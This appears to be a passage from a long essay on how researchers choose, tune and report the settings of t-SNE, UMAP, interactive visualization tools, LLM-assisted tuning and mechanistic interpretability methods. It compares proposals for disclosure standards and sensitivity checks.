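The lack of motivation comes partly from peer review. Three of the 12 practitioners used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. The papers that Jeon and colleagues classed as misusing these methods had all passed review at major venues. Colleagues' advice also mattered. Five practitioners said fellow researchers recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two said they followed such recommendations without reservation. One participant said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked language models and got t-SNE, UMAP and PCA as suggestions.

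The specialists added other reasons. Two said that even the surveys meant to guide practitioners are hard for beginners to follow. Five blamed the polished libraries for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suggested that people may prefer pictures with well-separated clusters, and these methods tend to exaggerate the separation. Jeon and colleagues conclude that publishing more advice will not be enough, and favour tutorials and software that automates part of the work.

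The practitioners' own accounts support much of this explanation, though the specialists who offer it may be inclined to blame their audience because their advice has had little effect. The explanation probably applies to disclosure as well. If reviewers rarely ask for the perplexity value, authors lose nothing by leaving it out, and authors who report trying 20 values may face questions they could have avoided by not mentioning the other attempts.

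### What silence and interviews can each establish

When a paper does not state a perplexity, its authors may have kept the default, searched for the most convincing picture, tested a wide range and found that it made no difference, or published the value in their code. A review of papers can show how often authors leave settings out, but not which of these happened, so a missing value does not prove cherry-picking.

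An interview can distinguish between them, because the interviewer can ask what the analyst tried and why she stopped, but the answers depend on her memory and candour. Jeon and colleagues told participants that they did not intend to blame anyone. This may have encouraged candour, but some participants may still have understated how much they tuned. The questions also concerned participants' general experience, so the findings don't show how many published maps resulted from tuning by eye, or whether the papers disclosed it.

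Twelve interviews cannot establish a rate either. Even in a random sample of all practitioners, 8 out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 90%, at the 95% confidence level. This sample was not random, since half the participants came from one university community and its contacts.

Cashman and colleagues thought that most authors who reported no settings had used the defaults. That may be right for their sample, in which most maps came from PCA. But the interviews show that at least some users of t-SNE and UMAP change the settings to improve the picture, so it is risky to assume that unreported settings for those methods were the defaults. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Hyeon Jeon is an author of both.

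A more direct test would be to redraw published maps under a range of settings and check how often the printed version is unusually favourable to the paper's conclusion. This would require the original data and enough detail to reproduce the printed map first, which many of these papers do not provide.

### No comparable count for mechanistic interpretability

There seems to be no similar review for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that produces sparse autoencoders and circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes its standards as still evolving. Méloux and colleagues urge circuit researchers to report and justify their settings, but do not count how many already do. The seven studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each measured faithfulness differently, which shows how much practice varied but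 not how often researchers failed to describe what they did.

The closest count is of papers that disclose their assumptions, not their settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. For example, a claim that a particular latent causes a behaviour may assume that the autoencoder has recovered the model's own features rather than one of many equally good alternatives. Lin and Liu selected ten papers to cover several methods. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis.

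One person coded those ten papers, and Lin and Liu say that the sample cannot show how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 papers, who also found no dedicated section in any of them. But these coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. The two coders also agreed on the level of disclosure for only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26. Even a perfect version of this audit would not show whether papers report their settings, because researchers can list every threshold and seed without stating what their causal claim assumes, and vice versa.

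Conference checklists could help in counting how many papers disclose their settings. In the checklist for *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the authors answered yes when asked whether the paper specifies its hyperparameters and how they were chosen, and referred readers to the appendix. They also stated that they had run their experiments with three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Collecting such answers from hundreds of papers would be fairly easy, but someone would still have to compare them with the appendices, because they record what authors believe they have disclosed.

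## Letting users change the settings themselves

Some tools let the user choose a setting. If a paper doesn't explain why it uses a certain value, the user can try others and see whether the picture changes. But she can also keep trying values until she gets a picture she likes.

### What users see and can change

The simplest example is a control for the number of clusters. If a user changes it from 3 to 2 for the six points in the earlier k-means example, the grouping she gets depends on the starting centres. If the tool always uses the same seed, she sees the same grouping every time she returns to 2 and may think it is the only one.

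Other tools compute several versions in advance. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) describes one called Clustervision, which runs clustering with various numbers of clusters and lets users pick the result that best suits their task. The paper's own tool, also called t-viSNE, computes 500 t-SNE maps with different combinations of perplexity, learning rate and number of steps. It sorts them into 25 groups of similar layouts and shows the most central map from each group as a thumbnail, with five quality scores and their average under each thumbnail. The user opens the map that looks most promising and can later switch to another of the six highest-scoring maps.

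Chatzimparmpas and colleagues wanted the thumbnails to show the most diverse maps, which are not necessarily the best. This makes unusual layouts easy to find, but the thumbnails are a poor guide to how common a pattern is. One thumbnail may represent 200 nearly identical maps and another a single odd one, so a pattern in 5 of the 25 thumbnails doesn't necessarily appear in a fifth of the 500 maps.

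t-viSNE also displays information that t-SNE computes but does not normally show. By default, a dot's colour shows how densely packed its neighbourhood was in the original data, based on the width that t-SNE chose for that point. In one test, three clusters with different spreads came out about equally large on the map, and the colours revealed the difference. A dot's size shows how much error remains at that point. For a standard table of iris measurements, the largest dots lay inside the biggest cluster, where two species overlap.

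These displays would not expose the impostor datasets that Bergam and colleagues constructed. An impostor has the same widths and remaining error as the original, so the dots would have the same colours and sizes for both, even when one dataset is strongly clustered and the other weakly.

Vankwikelberge, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *ExClus*, describe a tool whose settings are harder to interpret. ExClus starts from a finished map, divides the dots into clusters, and explains each cluster by the attributes that distinguish it from the rest of the data. For one cluster of mouse cells, it showed two attributes, where the original study would have required a reader to compare nine colour maps. The program looks for the clustering with the highest value of

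*I* / (α + *n*^β)

where *I* is the amount of information in the explanations and *n* is the number of statistics the user has to read. Sliders set α, β and a time limit for the search. A higher α favours more clusters and longer explanations, and a higher β favours fewer and shorter ones.

Moving a slider slightly can change the result a lot. Suppose one clustering offers 100 bits of information in 10 statistics and another offers 250 bits in 40, with α at 250. At β = 1.6, the longer clustering scores higher, 0.41 to 0.35. At β = 1.7, the shorter one scores higher, 0.33 to 0.32, and the user suddenly sees a much coarser clustering. Vankwikelberge and colleagues report similarly abrupt changes in their experiments. With α at 0, the program found almost no clusters whatever the value of β, and with β at 1, changing α altered the results almost uncontrollably. They describe setting the two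 values as trial and error.

### Reasons for giving users control

Subramonyam and Hullman found that a few of the tools they reviewed let users set values such as the number of clusters, which they describe as a way to avoid depending on the tool authors' decisions. Users still depend partly on those decisions, because the author chooses which settings get a control. When Vankwikelberge and colleagues applied ExClus to data on 412 German districts, two of the clusters contained only a handful of districts, and changing α and β made this worse. The problem disappeared when they changed the rule for merging clusters, which has no slider, so a user with only the sliders could have searched for a long time without finding the cause.

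A user who controls the settings can also check whether a pattern persists as they change. If two groups of dots stay apart as she raises the perplexity from 5 to 50, the gap between them does not depend on one particular value. She can test any pattern that matters to her, while a printed paper can show only the variations its author included. t-viSNE lets her select some dots and rank the maps again by their quality for those dots. If the dots are scattered in the maps that represent them best, she has reason to doubt that they form a group. But she can also use the ranking to find the map that makes a group she already believes in look most convincing, especially as she chooses the quality measure.

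A third reason is that a tool's author cannot tune it for data they have never seen. General advice is of limited help. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) reports that published rules of thumb for t-SNE sometimes contradict each other and do not suit datasets of every type or size. The best settings also depend on the user's purpose. Five clusters may be best for an overview of customer types, and fifty for finding a rare kind of fraud.

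These are reasons to expect control to help, but testing whether it does is harder. A convincing test would use data with a known structure and compare the conclusions of people who can change the settings with those of people who cannot. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues evaluated t-viSNE in a user study and describe the results as promising. In Subramonyam and Hullman's review, however, only 8 of the 52 papers measured how well users performed, and only 19 described or quantified what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful case study to an existence proof, since it shows that a tool can help at least once but is little evidence that it helps on average.

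### More tries, more accidents

Interactive tools make it easy to try another setting, which raises the risk of finding accidental patterns. If one map in ten shows false groups, a user who looks at 20 independent maps has an 88% chance of seeing some. t-viSNE computes 500 maps before the user has looked at any. A user moving a slider may not count a brief glance at an unhelpful map as a try.

That figure is lower when the settings are correlated. Suppose 20 settings form five independent blocks of four, and maps within a block always agree. The chance of at least one spurious pattern then falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

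But correlation also makes a chance pattern look more persistent. A user might reasonably trust a pattern that appears in at least 8 of 20 maps. If the maps were independent, a spurious pattern would appear that often only about 0.04% of the time. With the five blocks, it has to appear in only two blocks, which happens about 8% of the time. Trying twenty nearby perplexities is therefore a weaker test than it seems, and the user would learn more by also varying the seed, the sample of data and the mapping method.

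A user can also explore one half of the data, choose her settings, and then check what she found by drawing a single map of the other half with those settings. A pattern that came from chance in the first half will probably not appear in the second. This check does not help when the setting itself creates the pattern. For example, t-SNE at perplexity 2 breaks a random cloud of points into clumps, and it would do so in both halves.

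A tool could help users check for false clusters by shuffling each column of the data separately and mapping the shuffled copy with the same settings. Shuffling destroys most groups that depend on relations between columns, so if the copy shows equally clear clusters, the user should not trust those in the original map. t-viSNE has no such check, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues leave the problem of clusters in random data to future work.

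### Letting software choose

A program can search the settings more consistently than a person with a slider if it has a score to optimise. Van der Hoorn and colleagues list several scores that researchers have used to choose settings automatically, including t-SNE's own error, its equivalent for UMAP, and the silhouette score of the finished map. They propose two more, which require labelled data but can be calculated without making a map.

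Their scores use the network of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before placing any points. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall measures how much of its own class it is linked to. Suppose a point belongs to a class with 49 other members and has 10 equally strong links, 9 of them to that class. Its precision is 90%, but it is linked to only 18% of its class. With 60 equally strong links, 45 of them to its class, precision falls to 75% and the share of its class rises to 92%, so someone still has to decide how to balance the two.

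Van der Hoorn and colleagues intend these scores for analysts who expect certain groups and want to know why a map does not show them. The scores are useful for telling whether the groups were lost in the layout or were already missing from the network, in which case no later step can recover them. But an analyst who chooses a perplexity because it links points with the same label cannot then cite the map as independent evidence that the labels mark real groups.

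*Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (Susam and Mu, 2026) uses a language model to search for better settings. The system, AutoTuneVis, draws a map and gives the model the image, the coordinates, a set of quality scores and the current settings. The model returns a score out of 10, a written diagnosis and new settings to try. The loop ends when the score changes by less than 0.1, when the model has no further recommendations, or after ten rounds. In one run on 13,800 kidney cells, the model raised the perplexity from 30 to 80 and changed three other settings at the same time, and the score it gave the map rose from 6.8 to 8.9.

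The model was used to evaluate its own output, so Susam and Mu also asked four experts to rank maps without knowing how each was made. The table gives the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). PaCMAP is a newer method of the same kind as UMAP.

| Method | Default settings | Settings chosen by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 2.38 | 1.46 |
| UMAP | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| PaCMAP | 1.46 | 1.62 |

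The experts clearly preferred the tuned t-SNE maps to the default ones, but they ranked the default UMAP and PaCMAP maps slightly above the tuned versions. They also preferred the model's maps to those from a random search in 14 of 18 cases. Because they judged the maps by qualities such as cluster separation and coherence, their rankings show which maps looked better to specialists, not whether anyone would draw more accurate conclusions from them.

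In a second version of the system, the language model designs a formula that combines the quality scores, then searches for settings that raise the combined score. With one formula, the language model and random search each won three of six comparisons. The three language models that Susam and Mu tested wrote different formulas. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a weight of 0.35 to the silhouette score and 0.10 to stress, which measures how much the map distorts distances. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 0.25 and 0.15. In almost all the runs, improving the overall arrangement made local neighbourhoods or cluster separation worse, so the weights affect which map scores highest.

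With automated tuning, people therefore choose a score instead of a perplexity. This helps because an author can state the score's formula before seeing any maps, and others can apply it to the same data. But the formula can favour the same kinds of maps that a person would. The silhouette score in AutoTuneVis measures how well a map separates cell types that biologists have already labelled, so a search for high scores favours well-separated classes, much like the practitioners who told Jeon and colleagues that they tuned by eye.

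Jeon and colleagues argue for automating the repetitive work of configuration while leaving final decisions, such as which technique to use, to the analyst. They worry that if tuning were fully automatic, people would no longer learn through practice what the settings do, and would be less able to recognise a badly configured map. They also reject the idea of a single best map and want analysts to compare several with their task in mind. They leave open how much to automate. Among other things, they suggest an assistant that estimates how much a user knows and warns them about settings that seem unsuitable.

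This division of labour seems sensible, but the analyst can still be misled by a map that looks good by chance. If the software offers six good maps and she publishes the one with the clearest clusters, she has still selected for separation, though from a smaller and better set. The steps that Jeon and colleagues recommend offer some protection. The analyst identifies her task, chooses a technique and a quality score that suit it, and only then tunes the settings. If she keeps to that order, she cannot pick the score that happens to favour her preferred map.

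### What a tool needs to save

Two people can set the ExClus sliders to the same values and still get different clusters. The "recalc" button starts the search from scratch, but "refine" starts from the clustering already on the screen, so its result can depend on what the user tried before. The result can also depend on the computer, because a faster one may examine more clusterings within the time limit. A colleague who knows only that α was 250 and β was 1.6 may therefore be unable to reproduce the clustering.

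When a user exports a picture, the tool should save every setting that affects it, including those without a control, along with the seed, the software version and a record of exactly which data it used. If the picture builds on an earlier result, as it does after "refine", the tool should save that result too. For a search with a time limit, it should also save the number of steps completed. The tool can write all this to a file during export, which helps because a user who has tried thirty combinations may not remember which one produced the picture.

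The exported picture can be reproduced from its settings, but readers also need a history of the other settings the user tried to see how she arrived at it. t-viSNE provides part of this history by letting users store and reload earlier runs and attach notes. A fuller history would distinguish the maps the program computed from those the user saw. Readers would learn much more about the selection from "500 computed, 25 shown, 4 opened, 1 exported" than from the exported map's perplexity. If the history also keeps the pictures, or enough detail to redraw them, readers can count how many showed the pattern.

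A history can also help the search. AutoTuneVis records the complete settings in every round, because the language models usually changed several at once and a list of changes would make their effects hard to separate. When Susam and Mu withheld this record from one model while it tuned UMAP, its best maps scored no higher on the combined formula than the starting map (8.31, against 8.67 with the record). They ran this test only three times, on one dataset, but a person who moves several sliders at once has the same difficulty separating their effects.

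A tool can't record what an analyst does outside it. If she draws thirty maps in a separate program before opening t-viSNE, the saved history will begin with the thirty-first, and readers will know about the first thirty only if she mentions them.

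## Proposals for what to report

Readers depend on the paper for anything that a tool does not save. Researchers have proposed several lists of what papers should report, some for machine learning in general and others only for interpretability. Few of these lists cover both how an author chose a setting and whether the result holds under a different one.

### Seven items for visualization tools

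Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that anyone who publishes an interactive tool for inspecting models should report:

1. all datasets in the examples and evaluations
2. any limits on scale and memory
3. how long users will need to learn the tool, and how long the experts in the case studies took
4. what confused users and where they failed
5. summary statistics for the model, pipeline and deployment, before and after any change that the tool inspired
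6. the parameters and values behind the examples, for any pre-processing step that has parameters, and how the authors reached those values
7. how the authors explored the data and found their example insights, including the time and effort it took

Items 6 and 7 cover the search for settings and the search for insights, but Subramonyam and Hullman don't specify a format for either. "We explored the data for several weeks" would arguably satisfy item 7, though it would be more useful to report how many analyses were tried and how many were kept.

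They also encourage authors to document choices they made arbitrarily or for convenience, so "we kept the default" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise, authors who feel obliged to justify every value might come up with a reason afterwards.

The list doesn't mention seeds or tests of other settings, so a paper could follow all seven items and still rely on a map whose patterns disappear at a different perplexity. Subramonyam and Hullman call their suggestions tentative because they have not rigorously evaluated them, and they believe reforms need such evaluation to be effective.

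### Reporting how much searching took place

Authors who compare predictive models usually tune each one, keep its best version and compare the winners. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argue that such a comparison is incomplete without the number of settings tried, because a longer search tends to produce a better winner. They propose reporting the best score that a researcher could expect after *n* random trials:

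expected best = Σ *v* × (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(*V* < *v*)ⁿ)

The sum is over the different scores *v* from the completed trials. P(*V* ≤ *v*) is the share of those trials that scored *v* or less, and P(*V* < *v*) is the share that scored less than *v*. The expression in brackets is the chance that *v* is the highest of *n* scores drawn from those trials.

Suppose four random settings of method A score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, while method B scores 0.72 whatever its settings. With two trials, the chance that A's best score is 0.80 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The chances of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so A's expected best score is about 0.71.

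| Number of trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

A researcher should expect B to do better if they can run only one or two trials, and A to do better if they can run three or more. The calculation uses only trials that the author has already run.

Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in practice. They ran 50 random trials each of a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network to rate the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and the network did better with more. In another comparison, the best of three ways of representing words depended on whether the researcher had less than two hours, about a day or ten days of computing time. They also estimated that one published result had taken about 18 days of unreported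 computation on a graphics processor. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a later analysis of the proposal, describes the effect of the tuning budget on conclusions as one of its key findings.

An author who draws t-SNE maps at random settings could publish the same kind of curve for the maps' silhouette scores. Readers would then know whether a score of 0.8 was typical or the best of many attempts. But the formula assumes random settings, and many practitioners tune maps by hand, basing each attempt on the last. Dodge and colleagues consider manual search the least reproducible kind. Authors who tune by hand can still report how many maps they drew and how they chose among them.

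### Conference checklists and model training

Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, complete a checklist. One question on it is whether the paper specifies all the "training and test details" needed to understand the results, such as hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. The wording suits papers that train a model, but many interpretability papers only analyse models that someone else trained.

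Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, answered "not applicable" because he had not trained a model. The checklist's guidelines allow that answer only for papers without experiments, and his paper has some. He studied attention heads that focus on the preceding token in four Pythia models, using nine seeds of each at 16 points in training. He had to choose how to measure this focus, and also drew a two-dimensional map of how similarly the models had developed.

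He shared his code and data, and a footnote reports what happened when he measured attention differently, so his answer doesn't mean that he hid his choices. The results on when the heads develop stayed qualitatively the same, but those on where they sit in the model did not. A reader who looked only at the answer about settings would not know about this brief sensitivity analysis. One paper cannot show how often authors answer this way. The conference could avoid the problem by wording the question to cover the settings of every method behind a result or figure.

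Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should also state which sources of variation any error bars cover, such as the random starting weights. They should disclose whether the whole project took more computing power than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. This disclosure could reveal that authors tried many sparse autoencoders, but not that they tried many t-SNE maps, because forty maps of a small dataset take very little computing power.

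The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a similar checklist, the Responsible NLP Checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) lists its 23 questions. Those on experiments cover the hyperparameter search and the best values, the package versions and settings, and whether a result comes from a single run, an average or a maximum. The checklist's word "experiment" fits interpretability papers better than "training" does. But authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" to the main question on experiments don't have to justify skipping the questions under it.

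*REFORMS* (2023) is a reporting standard for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields, and it adds to each field's existing norms. Authors can use it from the planning stage, referees can use it to find shortcomings, and journals can require it. It also mentions a systematic review that used a different checklist, CLAIM, to filter papers. If later reviews filtered papers by whether they report settings, papers that omit them could be excluded.

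### Stability scores for circuits and features

Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits often changed when they resampled the prompts, want circuit researchers to report and justify their settings and, ideally, to run a sensitivity analysis. If a mechanism appears only under particular settings, they say, the paper must disclose this. They also recommend varying the intervention, for example by changing the strength of the noise that corrupts a prompt.

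Méloux and colleagues' most specific proposal is a minimum score for calling a circuit stable. The researcher repeats the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and computes the average Jaccard index over all pairs of resulting circuits. An average above 0.8 could count as stable, and a paper reporting a lower average should include a caveat. They call this threshold preliminary. Their own average across models and tasks was 0.56.

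To reach a Jaccard index of 0.8, two circuits of equal size must share more than 80% of their connections. If each has 100 connections, they must share at least 89. If each has ten, they must share at least nine, since sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82, and sharing eight gives 8/12, or 0.67.

The average can still hide a serious disagreement. Suppose 90 of the 100 samples give one circuit and the other 10 give another that shares no connections with it. Of the 4,950 pairs, 4,050 have an index of 1 and 900 have an index of 0, so the average is 0.82 and the result passes. Such a split could occur in practice, since Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several separate peaks in the distribution of the index for GPT-2 small. They recommend reporting how much circuits vary as well as the average, and a histogram of the pairwise scores would show the split.

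Resampling the prompts also leaves the other settings, such as the replacement value, untested.

Barez and colleagues propose stability measures for a wider range of methods, as one of five parts of an evaluation framework. Researchers would run a method with several seeds, measure how well the results agree, and report both the findings that persist and those that depend on the seed. They would then test whether the main claims hold under other settings and paraphrased inputs. Sensitivity to settings is

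(highest result − lowest result) / average result

over all the settings tested. Suppose a researcher keeps the 100, 200 or 400 highest-scoring connections, and the circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The sensitivity is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.75, or 0.4. If she tests a different range, the result can change a lot.

| Connections kept | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 190, 200, 210 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.03 |
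| 200, 400 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 100, 200, 400 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 50, 100, 200, 400 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.85 |

The method is the same in every row. Barez and colleagues specify "reasonable" variations, but an author who wants a low score can define "reasonable" narrowly. The score therefore means little unless she also lists the settings she tested and explains why she tested no others.

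The sensitivity also depends on how the author expresses the result. If she reports the shortfall from perfect faithfulness instead of faithfulness itself, the values for the same three circuits are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. The highest minus the lowest is still 0.30, but the average is now 0.25, so the sensitivity is 1.2 instead of 0.4.

Researchers should measure how much the explanation changes as well as how much its score does, because the explanation can change even when sensitivity is low. In Méloux and colleagues' Greater-Than test, the sensitivity across the six configurations with nearly equal errors is about 0.05, yet two of those circuits shared only three connections.

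The measure of consistency across paraphrases can also be lenient. It is 1 minus the ratio of an effect's variance across paraphrases to the average squared effect. If switching off a component has an effect of 0.8 with one wording and 0.4 with another, the variance is 0.04 and the average squared effect is 0.40. The consistency score is then 0.9, even though the effect is half as large with the second wording.

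### Records for an auditor

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper proposes that researchers develop shared guidelines on a public platform where people can also post replications, criticisms and negative results.

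Lan and colleagues offer, as an example for discussion, a guideline to report the interventions, their settings, the thresholds, the datasets and the code in a structured format, so that an auditor can recompute the same statistics. For a circuit, a researcher might record that they replaced each removed connection with a signal from a corrupted prompt and kept the top 200 connections. Lan and colleagues don't propose a fixed set of fields.

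They describe a hypothetical audit that shows why such a record needs to include the measure of success. In it, researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to label a patient description as urgent. The auditors obtain the model, code, seeds and data, and reproduce the main plots. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the "urgent" label. When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non-urgent", several of the supposedly important components have little effect or even a negative one.

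For example, restoring a component might raise the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.36 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30, with other outputs making up the rest. The odds of "urgent" against "non-urgent" would then fall from 1.5 to 1.2. A reader told only that the component "increased the urgent prediction" would not know that these odds had fallen.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check written claims about minimal circuits (circuits with no unnecessary parts). In a trial on a toy explanation, it found evidence for eight of ten guidelines. The other two were testing several seeds and exploring what happens when two connections tie for removal. Such a tool could help authors notice missing tests with little effort, but it checks only whether the text contains evidence, so someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

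### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals on six kinds of information. A dash means that the proposal does not explicitly include the item.

| Proposal | Values | Tuning process | Seeds | Sensitivity | Failed attempts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramonyam and Hullman | Yes | How the authors reached the values | – | – | Effort behind the example insights; users' failures | – |
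| Dodge and colleagues | Ranges searched, in their own experiments | Search method and number of trials | Can be part of the search | Spread of scores across trials | Every trial counts towards the curve | Released for their own experiments |
| NeurIPS checklist | Yes | How the authors chose the values | Sources of variation behind error bars | – | Whether unreported runs took extra computing power | Encouraged but not generally required |
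| ACL checklist | Yes | The search and the best values | Single run, average or maximum | – | – | Implementations and package versions |
| Méloux and colleagues | Yes | Justification of choices | – | Ideally across settings, plus at least 100 resamples | Mechanisms that appear only under particular settings | – |
| Barez and colleagues (stability only) | – | – | Several, with an agreement score | Yes, with a formula | Fragile findings as well as robust ones | – |
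| Lan and colleagues | Interventions and thresholds | – | Yes | Part of the audit | Negative cases | Yes |

The general checklists better cover how authors chose their settings, while the recent interpretability proposals better cover whether other settings change the result. Authors need to report both. Without an account of the search for settings, a sensitivity analysis could cover only a narrow range around a value picked because its results looked good. A full account of the search would reveal that selection, but without a sensitivity analysis readers would have to guess how much it mattered.

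### A disclosure for one map

The following disclosure combines these items for the invented map of dog photographs from the start. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| Item | Illustration: disclosure for an invented t-SNE map |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's activity for photographs of dogs may fall into two groups |
| Data | 2,000 photographs, with 512 activity values each from layer 12; no photographs removed and no rescaling |
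| Software | t-SNE in scikit-learn 1.6 |
| Values | Perplexity 30, PCA start, learning rate 50, early exaggeration 12, 1,000 steps, seed 42 |
| Tuning process | Tried perplexities 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50; kept 30 because it gave the widest gap between clusters |
| All attempts | Nine maps in three hours: the six above, and three UMAP maps with 5, 15 and 50 neighbours. Four showed two clusters (t-SNE at 20, 30 and 40; UMAP at 15) |
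| Rule for counting two clusters | Silhouette score of at least 0.6 on the map when k-means divides the dots into two groups; chosen after seeing the first map |
| Sensitivity | At perplexity 30, two clusters in 17 of 20 maps from random starts and in 16 of 20 maps of random subsets of 1,800 photographs. At perplexity 50, the clusters merge |
| Original data | Silhouette score of 0.06 for the same two groups, using all 512 values |
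| Files | Photographs, activity values, code and all 49 maps in a public repository |

A colleague who reads this learns that the author chose the perplexity that best supported the claim, that most of the first nine maps did not show two clusters, and that the groups are barely separated in the original data. These facts support the claim that two groups may exist, but not that the model has two distinct notions of a dog.

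The sensitivity tests start t-SNE from random layouts because changing the seed has little effect when it starts from a PCA layout, the default. Twenty seeds with the default start would have produced almost the same map each time, making the test look more thorough than it was.

### Cost and fixed bars

Most of this disclosure takes very little work. An author who takes notes as she works already knows which values she tried and why she kept one. Computing forty extra maps of 2,000 photographs would probably take a few minutes.

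Other methods take much more computing to test. Repeating Hwang and colleagues' day-long SHAP run 100 times would take more than three months on the same machine. Most research groups can't retrain a large sparse autoencoder under many seeds and dictionary sizes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full framework may require too many resources for large studies.

*REFORMS* defends the extra work on the grounds that studies in many fields have repeatedly found reproducibility errors in research that uses machine learning. That justifies some extra work, but not every item on a list. A sensible compromise is to require everyone to describe their settings and attempts, and to expect sensitivity tests mainly for the settings most likely to change the central claim. Authors who can't run a test can say so and limit their claim accordingly.

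Barez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may have no theoretical basis and need calibration, and Méloux and colleagues want the research community to discuss where to set theirs. A fixed threshold may also affect how researchers choose their settings. A circuit with one connection can have a perfect Jaccard index across samples while explaining almost nothing, so a researcher under pressure to reach a threshold of 0.8 could choose settings that favour such a circuit without meaning to mislead anyone.

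Méloux and colleagues reduce the risk that researchers will tune their settings to meet the threshold. They recommend reporting how the circuit's error varies as well as its overlap, and they ask only for a caveat when a circuit falls below the threshold. Journals that used the threshold to reject papers would create a stronger incentive to tune for it. Publishing the overlap index alongside the circuit's size and error would let readers apply their own standard.

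Lan and colleagues respond to the broader worry that standards would restrict a young and fast-moving field. They want guidelines to be minimal, well justified and open to revision, and they expect general techniques, such as replacing a model's internal signals, to outlast particular programs. This is plausible for some items, because any method that removes a connection needs a replacement signal. Reporting which replacement was used would still make sense if every current search program disappeared. A rule about one program's threshold would become outdated much sooner.

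### Box-ticking and changes in practice

A rule may have little effect if authors fill in a form without thinking. Jinnath and Zhao studied the published checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language research conference. When authors in the main track answered "no", 44.9% of their explanations were poor or in bad faith, often because they were very short or empty. In about 6% of all checklists, answers to detailed questions contradicted the answer to the main question above them.

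These figures cover the whole checklist, including ethics and the use of data, so they don't show how carefully authors answered the question on hyperparameters. Readers can also learn from a poorly explained "no" that the information is missing. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would eliminate empty answers, but authors could easily write longer ones that reveal no more. A settings file that a program can run would be harder to fill in carelessly, since anyone could check whether it reproduces the figure.

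Some evidence suggests that checklists improve reporting. When Dodge and colleagues examined 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, none reported everything they recommended. Natural language processing conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020, partly based on their work. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the checklist and found evidence that authors reported hyperparameters, validation performance and summary statistics more often after its introduction. Other changes in the field may have contributed, and Dodge co-wrote both the original recommendations and this evaluation.

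Magnusson and colleagues also found that submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This gives some reassurance to authors who fear that admitting to a long search will count against them, but it doesn't prove that disclosure helps a paper, because careful researchers may both report more and do better work. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release code, although reviewers gave those that did an 8% higher reproducibility score.

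The evidence comes from language research in general, where most authors can compare models by their test scores. None of the interpretability proposals has comparable evidence yet, and Lan and colleagues write that they have not yet gathered users for their platform. A workshop could run a fairly simple trial by requiring a disclosure like the one above from a random half of its accepted papers. Volunteers could then try to redraw the figures from both halves and test them under other settings.
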